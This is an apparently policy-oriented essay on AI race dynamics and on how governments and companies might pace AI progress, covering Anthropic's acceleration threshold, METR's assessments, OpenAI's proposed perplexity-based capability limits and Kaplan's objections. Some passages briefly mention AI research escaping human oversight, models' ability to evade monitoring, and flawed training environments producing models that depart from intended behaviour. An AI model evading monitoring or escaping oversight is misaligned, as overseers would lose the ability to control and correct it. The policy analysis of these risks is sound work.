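*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competition locks the world into a dangerous equilibrium. It represents a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety while a rival continues therefore always makes a country less secure, so both countries keep safety to a minimum. But this conclusion depends heavily on leaving the harm from a shared disaster out of the formula. Armstrong and colleagues include that harm, and in their model, teams that trust each other enough can choose full safety.

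Others think that calling the situation a race helps to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners, even if nobody was racing. The China researcher Kyle Chan gave this view some support when he told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and mainly want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government services. If he is right, American officials who rush towards artificial general intelligence to beat China may be pursuing a goal that the Chinese government doesn't share.

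That argument has limits. Chan also said that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. And government plans don't determine what companies do. DeepSeek's founder has openly described artificial general intelligence as the company's goal.

| Sign of entrenchment | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | Anthropic withheld most of METR's strongest evidence because it could help other developers |
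| Military programmes | Chinese agencies have long sought military uses, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four leading American developers |
| Heavy investment | Private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web |
| Interest groups | The market value of Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, rose from $7 billion to $65 billion within months of its listing, according to CAISI |
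| Policies justified by the rival | Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models |

All the signs of an arms race are present, but not all of them point to a race between governments. Anthropic's secrecy protects it from OpenAI as much as from China, and most of the American investment would probably have happened without a Chinese rival, because the companies are also competing for customers. The investment figures also leave out government money, which probably matters more in China. The commercial race therefore looks well entrenched, but the race between the two governments looks less so. The US government still licenses some chips for sale to China, and the two countries' presidents keep meeting. However, nothing they have agreed to so far would slow either country down, so it is unclear whether they could accept a limit that would.

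## How should governments and companies act while the pace is uncertain?

Governments should probably start now on measures that take years to set up or that have few downsides if progress stays steady, such as hiring experts and making companies report their internal progress. Whether they should also restrict AI development immediately depends on how likely progress is to accelerate further and whether a warning would come early enough to act on.

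### Acting early or waiting

In this invented example, a government either introduces strict AI rules now or waits, and the pace of AI progress either stays the same or increases. The numbers are losses in arbitrary units.

| | The pace holds | The pace rises |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | 10 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | 80 |

Acting early leads to a loss of 10 if the pace holds, because companies have to follow rules that aren't needed yet. If the pace rises, the loss is 30, because the rules prevent most of the harm but not all of it. Waiting leads to no loss if the pace holds and a loss of 80 if it rises.

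If *p* is the chance that the pace rises, acting early has an expected cost of 10 + 20*p* and waiting has one of 80*p*, so acting early is better when *p* is above 1/6, or about 17%. In METR's 2025 survey, the median expert put the chance of a large acceleration before 2029 at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. With these costs, the expert would act early and the superforecaster would wait.

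The harm a wrong decision would do matters as much as the forecast. If the harm from needless rules is 25 instead of 10, the break-even chance rises to 33%. Two people who agree about the pace of AI can therefore still disagree about what to do if one expects the rules to delay useful medicines and the other expects some extra paperwork.

Waiting looks better if the government can watch for acceleration and respond to it. If it always notices in time, and the rules it then introduces keep the cost down to 40, watching beats acting early unless the chance of acceleration is above 50%. That threshold falls to 25% if the evidence has only an even chance of coming in time, and to 17% if it always comes too late. If each false alarm leads to needless rules at a cost of 10, the 38% false alarm rate in the simulations by Ho and colleagues would lower the threshold from 50% to 38%.

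At the moment, evidence of an acceleration would probably come late. A doubling of the pace takes about six months to show up on the public index, and even a quick law like California's took a year. If the doubling time for time horizons fell from four months to two, AI would handle tasks about 500 times as long after those 18 months. Preparation would make a warning much more useful. If a legislature had already drafted its law and could pass it in three months, the increase by then would be 23-fold, which is still large.

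### Rules that take effect when acceleration is measured

The acceleration threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is one such rule. The version in force since July 2026 applies when progress is observed or expected at twice the earlier rate and AI's own work is a plausible cause.

Including expected progress partly solves the problem of slow detection, since Anthropic can act before the scores confirm a change, but it also makes the outcome depend on the company's own forecast. The condition about causes makes sense in a policy about AI research escaping human oversight, but a government that copied the threshold should probably drop that condition. If a company doubled its pace just by buying more chips, lawmakers would have equally little time to respond.

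In August, Anthropic publicly said its speed-up was below two. METR later calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from a private indicator and thought the company might already have crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Cotra notes that Anthropic's share prospectus said at the start of November that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

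A rule that takes effect only when the pace of AI progress has doubled works badly when plausible estimates of the speedup range from 1.3 to 3 times, because nobody can tell whether a company has reached the threshold. A better rule might take effect once there is, say, a one-in-four chance that the pace has doubled. A company would then gain nothing by pointing out that its estimate of 1.97 is below two.

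Anthropic also assesses its own risks. METR had already reviewed the February report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

Anthropic's policy seems to require much less than a halt when the threshold is crossed. The 2025 version imposed heavy duties at its highest research threshold, including security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to hold models back until its own safeguards were ready. METR calls the current threshold an early warning, and the main duties visible to outsiders are to assess the risks and report on them.

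### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose a stronger measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before exceeding each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

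Altman and Brockman have changed their position considerably. In 2023, they and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Now Altman and Brockman would rather never build it than give up human control. But they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

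OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September by calling for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, which left about eighteen months to agree on those standards.

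The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists log perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

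Negotiators might have little time to agree on a limit of, for example, 0.70. If the rates that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured apply to this scale, OpenAI would have needed almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at its old pace, but would need less than five months at its pace since February 2026.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own figures. He welcomes the idea of pacing AI development. He calls pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit.

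Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can rank models in the wrong order of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of 137, against 149 for o3, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

It could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

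Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer can make the score worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one piece of text in 200 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those pieces a one-in-a-million chance, its loss rises by about 0.07. That is enough to move a model from below 0.70 back to 0.76, yet hardly anyone using it would notice.

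Limiting perplexity would make it a less reliable guide to capability, an example of what economists call Goodhart's law. Perplexity has been a good guide because developers wanted to lower it and had no reason to distort it. Under a limit, they would look for ways to make models more capable at the same perplexity. An index of benchmark results would have the same weakness, since a company could put little effort into testing its model or leave out the benchmarks on which it does best.

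Existing laws rely on a measure with similar gaps. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers mostly assumed better AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning models.

A cap that companies can partly work around may still be worth having. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index at fixed perplexity. They improve 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap would at best slow the frontier from 14 points a year to about 7. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would move their researchers and chips to work the cap didn't cover.

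Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing AI, and that it could be part of a wider scheme. Kaplan wants to track three other things alongside it: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It would be harder to distort all of these measures at once than just one, particularly if outsiders tested the models on material the companies had never seen.

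Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they depend on the test data and on how each developer splits text into pieces, and therefore suggests looking first at the trend within each company. That would be enough to detect acceleration, but not to enforce a common limit.

### What outsiders would need to see

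The public most needs test scores for unreleased models, because a growing delay before release can hide a faster pace of progress. It also needs data on R&D compute to tell how much of a speed-up comes from extra experiments. Headcount data matters too, because Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor behind the company's acceleration, although METR did not reach that conclusion.

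Governments and companies should measure uplift through trials like METR's pilot with Fable 5, repeated with each new model. Staff estimates are a poor substitute. Anthropic's twelvefold figure, for example, came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji.

METR has a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. One way to do this is to have outsiders study private data and publish their own conclusions, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic.

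The weakness of that arrangement is that readers have to trust the evaluator. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies don't make standardised safety claims and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control. Cotra thinks the evidence itself has to be public before anyone can develop good standards.

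Anthropic objects that details of its research would help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing training methods but a weaker one against publishing a capability score every three months. OpenAI and Anthropic have released their pretraining loss curves despite the competitive disadvantage. Companies could give more sensitive data to a regulator in confidence, which would let officials check the conclusions without showing rivals how to copy the work. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a subpoena to get it.

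Neither California nor the EU requires a company to report how fast its unreleased models are improving. California's reporting duties cover safety policies, serious incidents and risk assessments. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes a set level, and to evaluate the most capable models. Anthropic made the announcement about its threshold in a securities filing. Securities law requires such filings to protect investors, and a company that isn't selling shares to the public would not have had to make one.

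The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Six AI companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

### Four positions and what they assume

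| Position | Belief about the pace | Main cost if the belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | Dangerous AI could arrive before anyone can respond to a warning | Years of delayed benefits |
| Prepare measures and trigger them later | Acceleration will be visible early enough to act on | The measures take effect too late |
| Build general capacity | There is time for institutions to mature, or they help at any pace | Capacity without any power to use it |
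| Avoid premature rules | Progress or its effects will be slow enough to correct mistakes | No rules when they are needed |

People can support a pause without believing that AI progress is accelerating, because their case depends more on the expected harm than on the pace. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they expect human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. If waiting could be that harmful, even a small chance of fast progress justifies acting early. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence for similar reasons. New data about the pace would therefore change few of these supporters' minds.

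Trigger-based measures suit someone who sees a moderate chance of acceleration and trusts the measurements that would set off the triggers. That trust is hard to justify now, because of the redactions and because the newest models are hard to measure. Better disclosure would strengthen the case for trigger-based measures more than the case for any other approach.

General capacity includes a well-staffed regulator, stronger computer security and a plan for people who lose their jobs. OpenAI's April 2026 paper on industrial policy covered topics ranging from the tax system to the length of the workday. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics called such ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The criticism is fair if broad preparation replaces specific duties on AI companies, but it is no reason to skip the preparation.

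The American administration prefers to avoid early rules. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Detailed rules go out of date sooner when models improve faster, which is a reason to write rules that officials can update quickly. It does not reduce the downsides of having no rules.

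Some measures make sense on all four views. Confidential reports on internal progress restrict nobody, and they would let sceptics see whether rules are still premature. Protecting unreleased models from theft is useful whether or not those models improve faster next year. Governments need officials who can test frontier models, because neither a pause nor a trigger can work without them. Research on verification also makes sense on all four views, and inspectors could start with voluntary trials at a few data centres.

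Drafting emergency powers in advance is more controversial, since a government may be tempted to use a law it already has ready. It would help if the rules lapsed after two years unless the legislature renewed them. The harm from needless rules in the example above might then fall from 10 to 5, and acting early would be worthwhile at a 9% chance of acceleration instead of 17%. Companies would still have to comply in the meantime, and a legislature might renew the rules out of habit. But lawmakers facing a deadline can loosen rules quickly, as when the EU took only eight months to postpone parts of its AI Act.
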